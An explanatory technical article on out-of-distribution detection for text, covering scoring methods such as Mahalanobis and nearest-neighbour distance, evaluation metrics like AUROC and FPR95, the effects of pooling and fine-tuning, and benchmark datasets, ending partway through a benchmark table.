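# Out-of-distribution detection for text using fine-grained representations

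## What is out-of-distribution detection for text, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution (ID). For text, a detector runs alongside the main model, scores each incoming text, and flags it if the score is too high. The system can then decline to answer, ask a person, or pass the text to another model. This is useful because models seldom fail visibly on unfamiliar input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in its predictions was 91%. The field's name also comes from that paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly,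 Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

Suppose developers train a news summariser on BBC articles, each paired with a short summary. One user pastes in a cooking recipe, an example from Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) in *AP-OOD*, and another pastes in a CNN article. The summariser can fail even on the CNN article, which looks safer than the recipe because it is English-language news about the same sort of events. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser of this kind in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, and a common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

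The detector has to catch both texts without having trained on recipes or CNN articles. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, point out that OOD text is unlimited in variety, so any collection of it is a guess about what will turn up later. Some detectors do train on such a collection, called auxiliary outlier data, which is often a broad sample of web pages. The stricter and more common setting allows training only on ID text.

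Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as OOD. Under the density definition used by Hofmann and colleagues, a text is OOD if its probability under the training distribution falls below some small threshold. Zhou and colleagues instead count a text as OOD if its correct label is not among the training classes, as do Zou, Guo and colleagues (2023) in *Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection*. The two definitions give different results for film reviews. IMDB holds long amateur reviews and SST-2 holds single sentences from reviews, but both use the labels "positive" and "negative". Zhou and colleagues therefore do not count either dataset as OOD to the other, while Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) use the pair as a test case in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*.

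Out-of-distribution detection shares some methods with two related tasks. Text anomaly detection is the task of finding unusual documents or single words in mostly normal text, often with no main model to protect. Hallucination detection is the task of identifying prompts that a language model is unlikely to answer truthfully, which may be ordinary prompts from the training distribution.

### From a text to a vector

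Nearly all the detectors here start from a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector using information from the other tokens. The word "season" therefore starts with the same vector in a recipe and a football report but ends up with different ones. Each layer produces one vector per token, called a token embedding, so a network of 12 layers produces 360 token embeddings for a text of 30 tokens.

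Most detectors want one vector per text, a pooled embedding, and there are two usual ways to get it. Ren and colleagues average the final-layer vectors h₁ to h_L of a text with L tokens:

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

They do this separately for the article and for the summary that the model writes, so every detector has an "input" and an "output" version. The alternative is to use the [CLS] vector. BERT-family models place an artificial token, [CLS], at the start of each text. A classifier built on top of the model reads only that token's final vector, so training pushes information about the whole text into it. Zhou and colleagues use this vector, and Uppaal and colleagues use its equivalent in RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

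Pooling discards much of the information in a model's token vectors. The translation model of Ren and colleagues uses vectors of 512 numbers, so the last layer alone produces 15,360 numbers for 30 tokens, and averaging the token vectors leaves 512. Fine-grained detectors exist because this loss can hide the details that distinguish a near miss from in-distribution text.

### Four standard scores

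An OOD detector gives each text x a score s(x) and flags x as OOD when the score exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires only ID data. The developers score a few thousand BBC articles that they kept out of training, then set the threshold so that 95% of the scores fall at or below it. They thereby accept that the detector will wrongly flag about one in twenty ID articles.

Throughout, a higher score means "more likely OOD". Many papers use the opposite sign, and their scores appear here flipped. (Some printed formulas need care for the same reason: Zhou and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both put a minus sign in front of the Mahalanobis distance while stating that higher means OOD, and the two cannot both be right.)

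**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** A classifier produces one raw number fⱼ, called a logit, for each class j. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(fⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ). The score is one minus the largest of them:

s(x) = 1 − maxⱼ pⱼ

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. They acknowledged that individual probabilities are poor measures of confidence, and claimed only that OOD inputs tend to have lower maximum probabilities than ID inputs, which is enough to rank them.

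**Energy.** This score uses the same logits but skips the conversion into probabilities:

s(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Suppose a classifier sorts articles into sport and politics. One text gets the logits 10 and 0, and another gets 4 and −6. The gap is 10 in both cases, so softmax gives "sport" a probability of 99.995% for each text and MSP cannot separate them. Their energies do differ, at about −10 and −4. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show a similar pair of real images. The highest softmax probability is 1.0 for the ID image and 0.99 for the OOD image, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11. They argue that training lowers the energy of ID examples, but softmax loses that signal because it subtracts out the overall level of the logits.

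**Mahalanobis distance.** Here the logits play no part. The detector computes the mean embedding μⱼ of each training class and a covariance matrix C, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. The score is the squared distance of the text's embedding h from the nearest class mean, in units of that spread:

s(x) = minⱼ (h − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μⱼ)

If the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a text two units from the mean gets a score of (2/2)² = 1 along the first axis and (2/0.5)² = 16 along the second. The Euclidean distance is the same in both cases. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the score for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It can also be computed without class labels. Ren and colleagues fit a single mean and covariance to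 all the training articles, and Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) call this label-free version "marginal" in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*.

**Nearest-neighbour distance (KNN).** The Mahalanobis score assumes that the embeddings of a class form one roughly elliptical cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on an image classifier's embeddings and it failed. Their alternative is to store every training embedding, scale all vectors to length one, and measure the distance from the new vector z to its k-th closest stored vector:

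s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, this is the distance to the nearest training example. A larger k keeps a single unusual training text from making every text near it look in-distribution. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 on one image dataset and k = 200 on another.

MSP and energy are computed from class logits, so they need a classifier. Hofmann and colleagues therefore rule them out for summarisation and translation. The two distances need only embeddings, which every transformer produces, so they are the natural candidates for the news summariser.

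### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Suppose a detector scores 25 texts, of which 20 are BBC articles and five are OOD. Eighteen of the BBC articles score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 18, and two unusual ones, say a quiz and a table of election results, score 45 and 50. The OOD texts score 25, 30, 35, 40 and 55.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD texts caught against the share of ID texts wrongly flagged, over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD text scores higher than a random ID text, so it can be computed by counting pairs. The 20 articles and 5 OOD texts form 100 pairs. The OOD text at 55 scores higher than all 20 articles, and each of the other four scores higher than every article except the quiz and the election table. The OOD text therefore scores higher in 20 + 4 × 18 = 92 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 92%. Random guessing would give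 50%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold keeps 95% of the ID texts. To keep 19 of the 20 ID articles, the threshold must rise to 45. Four of the five OOD texts score below that, so the detector accepts them and the FPR95 is 80%.

So a detector with a respectable AUROC can let through most OOD texts. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, while FPR95 depends on a single threshold in the upper tail of the ID scores. If the quiz had scored 20 instead of 45, AUROC would have risen from 92% to 96% and FPR95 would have dropped from 80% to zero. In the extreme case, if slightly more than 5% of the ID texts score above every OOD text and the rest score below all of them, AUROC is just under 95% and FPR95 is 100%.

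Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still a high FPR95. When Hofmann and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour score to the inputs of a summariser trained on BBC text, with Reddit posts as the OOD text, AUROC was 94.5% and FPR95 was 51.3%. Which of two detectors is better can also depend on the measure. In one image test by Liu and colleagues, switching from MSP to energy improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. FPR95 is closer to what an operator wants to know, since operators have to pick a threshold, but it also varies more. On one dialogue dataset, where the split into known and unknown classes varied at random, Podolskiy and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.6 ± 1.9 for their best detector and an FPR95 of 11.2 ± 10.5.

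Papers also use the name "FAR95" for two different quantities. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) uses it for the reverse quantity, the share of ID texts wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD texts. In the example above, catching all five OOD texts would require a threshold below 25, which would flag two of the twenty articles. That gives 10%, compared with 80% under the first definition, for the same scores. Zhou and colleagues use "FAR95" under the first definition. Podolskiy and colleagues note the confusion and report both versions, which are 31.2% and 50.7% for one of their weaker detectors. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs caught at the FPR95 threshold, which is 100% minus FPR95.

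### AUPRC and the share of anomalies

A third measure, AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD texts that the detector flags. When the 25 texts are ranked from highest score to lowest, the five OOD texts are at ranks 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/4, 3/5, 4/6 and 5/7, and the average, a standard estimate of the area, is about 70%.

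A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of OOD texts in the test set, here 5 in 25, or 20%. This share is the baseline for AUPRC, and it changes with the test set. If the example included ten copies of each BBC article, there would be 200 ID texts and the same five OOD texts. AUROC would stay at 92% and FPR95 at 80%, because both depend only on proportions within each group. AUPRC would fall to about 32%, because twenty false alarms would now come between the first and second OOD texts. But chance level would fall proportionally more, to 2.4%, so the lower AUPRC would be a larger improvement over guessing in relative terms.

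Hendrycks and Gimpel print the chance level next to every result for this reason. They tested a classifier of film reviews with product reviews as the OOD text. With OOD as the positive class, its AUPRC was 60%, against a chance level of 11%. With ID as the positive class, the same scores gave 99%, against a chance level of 89%. The choice of positive class can matter more than the choice of detector. For a model trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2 sentences, Uppaal and colleagues report an AUPRC of 99.4% with ID as the positive class and 14.7% with OOD as the positive class. The AUROC was 86.5% in both cases. An AUPRC is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing the share of anomalies and the positive class.

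### Near and far, semantic and background

Near-OOD text closely resembles the training data, and far-OOD text clearly does not. For the summariser, the CNN article is near and the recipe is far. There is no sharp line between the two. Ren and colleagues sort their datasets by type of document and check the result by counting shared word sequences, while Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, rely on human intuition about topic and task. The distinction matters because near-OOD text can be much harder to detect. Using averaged input vectors and the Mahalanobis distance, Ren and colleagues got AUROCs of 97% to 99.5% on Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues, but only 80% on articles from 38 other news publications and 65% on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

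Classifiers show the same drop. Zhou and colleagues compared scores on a large RoBERTa model, mostly using OOD text from entirely different tasks. The Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 98.5% and an FPR95 of 7.3%, compared with 94.1% and 35.0% for MSP. Energy did no better than MSP, despite any advantages it has on images. When Zhou and colleagues instead held out one class of a dataset as the OOD text, no combination of score and training method reached an AUROC of 80%.

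Out-of-distribution texts can also be classified by what has changed, regardless of how much. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on its label, and background features, which do not. Semantic shift is a change in semantic features, typically because of a new class, as when a system for booking flights gets a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change in source, style or genre. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews might be given book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "book" replaces "movie".

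We can use this division to predict which scores will fail. Write s for the semantic features and b for the background features, and assume that they are independent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y given the text is proportional to p(b | y) · p(s | y) · p(y). Background features do not depend on the label, so p(b | y) is the same for every y and cancels. This leaves p(s | y) · p(y), so an ideal classifier's probabilities do not depend on the background features. MSP is computed from those probabilities, so it should miss background shift.

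*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* supports this fairly well. It compares MSP with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity did better on 11 of 12 background-shift pairs. For a classifier trained on film-review sentences and tested on Yelp business reviews, AUROC was 57.5% with MSP and 98.7% with perplexity. On news from unseen categories, which is a semantic shift, MSP did better, with an AUROC of 78.9% against 60.2% for perplexity.

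It is debatable whether that Yelp result counts as a failure of MSP. The classifier was 94.4% accurate on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% accurate on its own test data, so flagging the reviews would have stopped a model that was working. But background shift can also reduce accuracy. A model that judged whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy when the source of the sentences changed. Because "OOD" describes where a text comes from, researchers have to measure the effect on accuracy separately.

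Detection performance also depends on the model that supplies the embeddings. Uppaal and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to RoBERTa embeddings before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to one task. With IMDB as the in-distribution data and SST-2 as the out-of-distribution data, a background shift, the AUROC was 99.6% before fine-tuning and 89.3% after. When the out-of-distribution texts were held-out categories from the same news source, it was 55.0% before fine-tuning, barely above chance, and 87.7% after. Their explanation is that general pretraining groups texts by domain, while fine-tuning splits a domain into its classes.

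Near-OOD text can involve either a semantic or a background shift. A headline from an unseen category of the same newspaper is a near, semantic case. Baran and colleagues tried eight detectors on such headlines, and the best reached an AUROC of 80.1%. The CNN article is a near, background case, though only by analogy, since a summariser has no class labels to define the split. The recipe differs from BBC news in both subject and style, and is the easiest of the three to detect.

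## Why does a single sentence vector miss text that is close to the training data?

The drop in performance from far-OOD to near-OOD text is even larger when measured by FPR95. Hofmann and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to the averaged input embeddings of a summariser trained on XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles that serves as a standard benchmark, and got these results:

| OOD text | AUROC | FPR95 |
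|---|---|---|
| Samsum (chat dialogues) | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Reddit posts | 98.6% | 2.4% |
| Newsroom (38 news publications) | 86.4% | 64.0% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 69.0% | 92.2% |

A detector that scored texts at random would accept 95% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles at this threshold, so accepting 92.2% is barely an improvement. The nearest-neighbour distance accepts 99.4% of them. It is unclear whether averaging the token embeddings of the generated summary instead of the article helps. With the same kind of model and the same datasets, Ren and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.4% for this version on CNN and Daily Mail, while Hofmann and colleagues report 62.7%.

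The difference between a CNN article and a BBC article can be lost at several stages. Training can remove it from the token embeddings, and averaging those embeddings can cancel or dilute it. Even if the difference survives averaging, it can have too little effect on the distance.

### Cancellation

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate cancellation with artificial texts of two tokens, where each token embedding has only two numbers. An ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). An OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every coordinate also gets random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the noise, the averages are:

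ID: [(1, 1) + (−1, −1)] / 2 = (0, 0)

OOD: [(−1, 1) + (1, −1)] / 2 = (0, 0)

The noise scatters both sets of averages around the origin by the same amount, about 0.07 in each coordinate. The two distributions are therefore identical, so any score computed from the average has an AUROC of 50%, even if it comes from a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds. The individual tokens are still easy to tell apart, because each OOD token lies about 2 units, or 20 standard deviations, from the nearest place where ID tokens occur. Attention pooling solves the example by learning to put most of the weight on tokens near one of those places.

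Information theory gives the general rule, which *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) applies to the task of identifying a text's author. Let H be the full set of token embeddings, h̄ their average, and Y whatever we want to know about the text. Then

I(Y; h̄) ≤ I(Y; H)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The two sides are equal only if the average is a sufficient statistic for Y, which means that the individual tokens add nothing about Y once the average is known. If half the texts in the two-token example are OOD, the tokens reveal one full bit about which kind a text is, and the average reveals none. But the inequality holds for any summary of the tokens, and it does not give the size of the loss in a real model.

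Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured something close to that loss. For a pair of texts they compare the averages of the token embeddings and also the covariances, which describe how the tokens spread around each average. Their measure of collapse is

(1 − d_μ) · d_Σ

where d_μ is the squared distance between the two averages and d_Σ is a distance between the two covariances, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The value is high when two texts have similar averages but differently spread tokens. The measure requires averages of length one, which the two-token example can meet if every token gets a third coordinate fixed at 1. Apart from the noise, the example then scores exactly 1, the worst possible value.

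BERT's average score on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts was 0.396. Two encoders derived from BERT, E5 and GTE, scored 0.029 and 0.018. Both had contrastive fine-tuning, which pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. This kind of training lowered the score in seven of the eight encoders tested and raised it from 0.242 to 0.313 in the eighth.

Cancellation is therefore a real risk in a plain pretrained encoder but usually a small one in a model built to produce text embeddings. The scores are low largely because the token vectors of each text are close to their average. Averaging therefore destroys less token-level detail, but a finer detector also has less to use. Random pairs of Wikipedia texts are also an easy test, since most are about unrelated subjects and have different averages anyway. A near-OOD text is more likely to have an average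 close to those of ID texts. Hara and colleagues also did not test summarisers, whose training does not act on the average directly.

### Dilution

Averaging can also weaken a difference without cancelling it. If one coordinate of the ID token embeddings varies independently across tokens, with mean zero and standard deviation s, its average over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of s/√100, or 0.1s.

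If one token moves by 6s, the average moves by only 6s/100 = 0.06s, which is 0.6 of its standard deviation. The token itself is easy to spot, since the largest of 100 normal tokens is typically at about 2.5s.

If instead all 100 tokens move by 0.5s, the average also moves by 0.5s, which is five of its standard deviations. No single token stands out, because the largest value typically rises only from about 2.5s to 3.0s, and many normal texts contain a token that high.

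With Gaussian noise, and a detector that flags high values, the two rules perform as follows:

| Change | Average: AUROC | Average: FPR95 | Maximum: AUROC | Maximum: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 100 moves by 6s | 66% | 85% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| All 100 tokens move by 0.5s | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | about 80% | 76% |

In general, if m of n tokens move by δ, the average moves by mδ/(s√n) of its standard deviations. The average is therefore worse at detecting a single odd token in a longer text. In a text of 400 tokens, one token at 6s moves the average by only 0.3 standard deviations, even though it is about twice as far out as the largest normal token, which is at about 3.0s.

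Statisticians know this as the problem of detecting sparse and dense signals. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) shows that, with a very large number of values, a test based on the maximum detects a slight shift in many values no more often than it raises false alarms, and the same is true of a test based on a sum when a few values shift strongly.

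There is also a middle range in which neither rule is best. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* analyses a test that checks whether too many values are moderately high, even if none is remarkable alone. According to *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010), this test can improve on the maximum when the number of shifted values is between roughly the fourth root and the square root of the total. For 100 tokens, that would be about three to ten, although the theory concerns much larger numbers. A simpler option is to run a maximum test and a sum-of-squares test together, which did well on both sparse and dense signals in the simulations of *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020).

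Both the average and the maximum do worse on real text than in the table. Ordinary articles contain rare names and typos, and *DiFA* (2026), which proposes a detector for single anomalous words, warns that the maximum can overreact to such isolated high scores. If one normal token in a thousand scores above 6s, nearly 10% of ID texts with 100 tokens contain such a token. A threshold that keeps 95% of ID texts must then be above 6s, so the maximum misses roughly half or more of the texts with one token moved by 6s.

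Tokens in the same text are not independent, so averaging them reduces noise less than it would if they were. In a text of 100 tokens, each with standard deviation s, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair raises the standard deviation of the average from 0.1s to about 0.33s. A shift of 0.5s in every token then moves the average by 1.5 standard deviations instead of five.

Whole sentences dilute each other too. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, consider a text of k sentences, each with a vector of length one. If the average cosine distance between two of the sentences is P, the average cosine distance between the pooled vector and its own sentences is

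1 − √(1 − P · (k − 1)/k)

For ten sentences this is 0.09 when P is 0.2, and 0.32 when P is 0.6. Pooling therefore does little harm to a text whose sentences are alike and much more to a varied one. The formula describes averaging sentence vectors, whereas a real encoder reads the whole text at once. Gao and colleagues tested the latter case by joining ten sentences from scientific papers and encoding them together. Across 600 such texts, the two distances still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

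*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) found that averaged token embeddings vary very little from text to text, and attributed this to the common words that all texts share. This need not hurt the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured relative to the spread of the data. If half the token vectors in each text were identical across texts, averaging would halve both the differences between texts and the spread, so the score would not change. But a transformer gives "the" a different vector in every context, so in practice common words can also add noise.

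A few diluted tokens probably don't explain why a single sentence vector misses CNN articles. For four OOD texts, one from each dataset, Hofmann and colleagues examined the tokens that their detector weighted most in the generated summaries. They found it hard to trace the abnormality to one token or a small group. Four texts are not much evidence, but news from another publisher seems likely to differ slightly in many places rather than greatly in one.

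Averaging token vectors works well for a difference spread across many tokens, if the tokens shift in the same direction and their noise is close to independent. A change of genre, such as from news to chat, probably meets these conditions. When only a few tokens are abnormal, a detector has to score tokens separately. Averaging also fails when tokens shift in opposite directions, no matter how many of them shift.

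### What fine-tuning removes

Pooling cannot recover information that the token embeddings do not contain. A film review classifier is trained to tell praise from criticism, which does not require its embeddings to encode a review's length or source.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested what this does to detection. They took RoBERTa and computed the Mahalanobis distance on its start-token vector, before and after fine-tuning it as a classifier. They used eight pairs of ID and OOD data. Four were background shifts, between two sets of film reviews and between two sets of online comments labelled for toxicity, each in both directions. The other four were semantic shifts, in which some classes of a news or dialogue dataset served as OOD text. The average FPR95 moved in opposite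 directions:

| Type of shift | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 29.9% | 81.0% |
| Semantic | 70.7% | 33.9% |

In the most extreme case, fine-tuning a model on SST-2 raised its FPR95 from 0.01% to 91.3% with IMDB as the OOD text. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences average 19, so length alone would almost separate the two datasets.

To find out what the model had lost, Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict two properties of a text from its vector at each stage of fine-tuning. One was the text's length, and the other was whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy on film reviews rose, while the accuracy of both probes and the AUROC on IMDB fell. This is only a correlation, but a further experiment supports the explanation, because three training methods meant to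 preserve pretrained features all improved the detection of background shift. The best of them lowered FPR95 from 81.0% to 60.3%, which is still twice that of the model without fine-tuning, and it raised FPR95 on semantic shift from 33.9% to 41.6%.

Chen and colleagues got a better compromise by keeping both models. They compute one distance with the pretrained model and one with the fine-tuned model, standardise each on ID data, and average the two scores. This gave an FPR95 of 36.9% on background shift and 36.1% on semantic shift, but it requires a second pass through a network for each text. Averaging the scores of two models fine-tuned from different random seeds also requires two passes, yet FPR95 on background shift was still 81.4%, so the gain comes from the pretrained features rather than from having two models.

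Uppaal and colleagues found an even larger advantage for pretrained vectors when the OOD text came from another domain. Their ID data were posts from 20 internet newsgroups, and their OOD data came from seven other datasets, including film reviews, image captions and requests to a virtual assistant. They compared the original pretrained RoBERTa with versions fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the training data). With the Mahalanobis distance, the original model had an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven datasets and 1.2% on the seventh. The best fine-tuned version had an FPR95 of 24.8% on RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. Stopping fine-tuning early helped. One version had an AUROC on RTE of 95.5% after one epoch and 91.9% after ten.

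The angles between the vectors support the explanation that pretraining groups texts by domain and fine-tuning splits a domain into classes. In the pretrained model, the centres of the newsgroup classes were only about 1.5 degrees apart, while the posts lay about 4.3 degrees from the centre of their own class. An unseen class from the same domain would therefore fall inside the pretrained cluster, which fits the pretrained model's near-chance AUROC on held-out news categories. After fine-tuning, the newsgroup class centres were about 91 degrees apart, and the FPR95 on the held-out news categories fell from 93.9% to 46.7%. Part of the pretrained model's failure is due to the Mahalanobis distance, since the nearest-neighbour distance on the same vectors had an AUROC of 81.6%.

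"Near-perfect" detection of domain shift also depends on which domains are compared. Newsgroup posts differ from captions and single sentences in length and layout as well as subject. The two sets of toxic comments are more alike, and on these Chen and colleagues got an FPR95 of 44.4% in one direction and 73.7% in the other with the same pretrained vectors and score.

Both papers date from 2023 and describe the encoders of that time. Chen and colleagues' largest model had 355 million parameters, and before fine-tuning it was worse at detecting background shift than the 110-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, with an FPR95 of 58.7% against 29.9%. Fine-tuning had opposite effects on the two types of shift in all three of their models, but the results do not establish how today's much larger generative models behave. They also do not show directly what happens in a summariser, which is also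 fine-tuned but without classes.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

A difference between ID and OOD text can remain after training and averaging and still have almost no effect on the score. The summariser's averaged embedding has 1,024 dimensions, and the Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all of them. For ID text, each dimension contributes about 1, so the total is about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. Suppose an OOD text is five standard deviations from the mean in one direction and normal in all the others. That adds only 25 to the total. The AUROC is then about 65% and the FPR95 about 86%, although a detector that used only that direction would be almost perfect.

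Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in an image classifier. The OOD images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance and looked normal in the rest, which made up a large part of the total. Their remedy is to fit a second mean and covariance to a broader background distribution and subtract the distance to it:

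s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Here z is the embedding of the text, μ and C are the mean and covariance of the training data, and μ₀ and C₀ are those of the background. The terms cancel in directions where the two distributions agree. Most of the deviation remains in directions where the background varies more. In the example above, if the background's standard deviation is ten times as large in the informative direction, the OOD text's score there falls only from 25 to 25 − 0.25 = 24.75, and the noise from the other 1,023 directions disappears. In a simulation of this kind by Ren, Fort and colleagues, with one informative dimension and many irrelevant ones, AUROC rose from 83% to 100%.

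A classifier needs no extra data to compute the relative distance. It measures the distance to each class and uses all the training data, without labels, as the background. On CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, the relative distance raised the AUROC of a pretrained BERT from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning, it no longer helped, as the plain distance reached 97.9% and the relative one 97.6%. Ren, Fort and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed the irrelevant features. That would be the same process that ruins the detection of background shift, but the removed features aren't needed to find unseen classes.

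A summariser's training data cannot serve as both foreground and background because, without classes, the two distances would be equal and the score always zero. Ren and colleagues therefore took the background from C4, a large collection of English web pages, and used 10,000 texts from each source. For a translation model, they used 100,000 sentence pairs collected from the web. Hofmann and colleagues could not compute the relative distance for their summariser with fewer than 1,024 background texts, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse.

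The relative distance helps most on near-OOD text, where there is the most room for improvement. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, it raised AUROC by about 18 points on CNN and Daily Mail, to 82.8%, and by about 13 points on Newsroom, to 93.0%. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test and got similar AUROCs of 81.4% and 91.7%. But the FPR95 on CNN and Daily Mail was still 62.6%, which means the detector accepted that share of the articles as in-distribution.

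The subtraction can also worsen detection. For the translation model, AUROC on legal text fell from 51.1% to 38.9%, so the detector tended to rank legal sentences as more typical than the model's own test data. Ren and colleagues point out that the legal text shared more single words with the training data than any other test set.

Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to separate the summariser's averaged embeddings of BBC articles from those of web pages. Used as a detector, it had an AUROC of 99.7% on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Hofmann and colleagues got 99.5%, with an FPR95 of 1.8%. The average must therefore still contain most of what distinguishes these articles from BBC news, so cancellation and dilution cannot be the main reason why the plain distance misses them. The plain distance fails because ID data alone are not enough to tell which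 directions matter. Adding web pages is enough in this case, possibly because a broad crawl of the web includes a good deal of similar news. On legal text, the same kind of classifier had an AUROC of 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

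## Which benchmarks are used, and what can they show?

Because researchers have no natural sample of OOD text, they build benchmarks from existing datasets, usually ones made for text classification. They treat one dataset as in-distribution and another as OOD, or they split the classes of a single dataset between the two. This choice determines what kind of shift a detector faces and how hard the shift is to detect. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from 20 internet newsgroups and scored texts with the Mahalanobis distance. AUROC was 98.3% when the OOD texts came from other datasets and 77.2% when they came from a newsgroup held out of training.

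### Pairs of classification datasets

The benchmark behind the higher of those two figures uses four datasets in turn as ID data: the film-review collections SST-2 and IMDB; 20 Newsgroups; and TREC-10, a set of questions sorted into six classes by the kind of answer required. For each ID dataset, the OOD texts come from the test splits of datasets made for other tasks. Four more datasets are used only as OOD text: MNLI and RTE, which contain sentence pairs for testing logical inference, and the English halves of two translation corpora, WMT16 and Multi30K. The test splits range from 500 questions to 25,000 film reviews.

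Zhou and colleagues read samples by hand to check that no OOD text belonged to a training class. This keeps the labels clean but makes the task easy, since a film-review classifier has to reject things like image captions. Their training method, which pulls texts of the same class together, averaged 99.5% AUROC and 1.7% FPR95. On IMDB the scores were 100% and 0%, so no later method can improve on them. Uppaal and colleagues got a similar result on newsgroup posts without fine-tuning.

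Gains at this level also say little about harder cases. The same training method raised AUROC on held-out newsgroups only from 77.2% to 78.5%.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* leaves out pairs of datasets from different tasks, on the grounds that users usually know what a system is for and seldom send it input meant for another task. This reasoning is convincing for a tool used inside a company, but less so for a public chatbot, where people type whatever they like.

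### Sets that separate kinds of shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* instead uses 12 background-shift pairs and only two semantic-shift pairs. Six of the background pairs come from SST-2, IMDB and Yelp business reviews, with each dataset used as ID against each of the others. The other six do the same with SNLI, MNLI and RTE, which are collections of sentence pairs. One semantic pair uses the five most frequent categories of HuffPost news as ID and the other 36 as OOD. The other splits DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia entries in 14 classes, into four ID and ten OOD classes.

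The evidence that perplexity beats MSP on background shift is strong. Perplexity from a language model fine-tuned on ID text did better than MSP on 11 of the 12 background pairs and on 20 further pairs made from five genres within MNLI. But a larger classifier removed most of perplexity's advantage on the one background pair where the researchers tried it.

The opposite result, that MSP does better on semantic shift, depends on only two pairs. On DBpedia, MSP had an AUROC of 88.8% and perplexity had 75.4%, but perplexity did better when measured by the share of ID texts wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts.

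Baran and colleagues built one test suite around distance from the training data and another around the type of shift. For the first, they trained a classifier on HuffPost headlines from seven classes, which average 10 words, and tested eight detectors on progressively less similar text. The nearest-neighbour distance did best on every set:

| OOD text | Group | Average length in words | Best AUROC |
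|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other classes | Near | 10 | 80.1% |
| Tweets | Near | 30 | 92.9% |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | Far | 10 | 96.4% |
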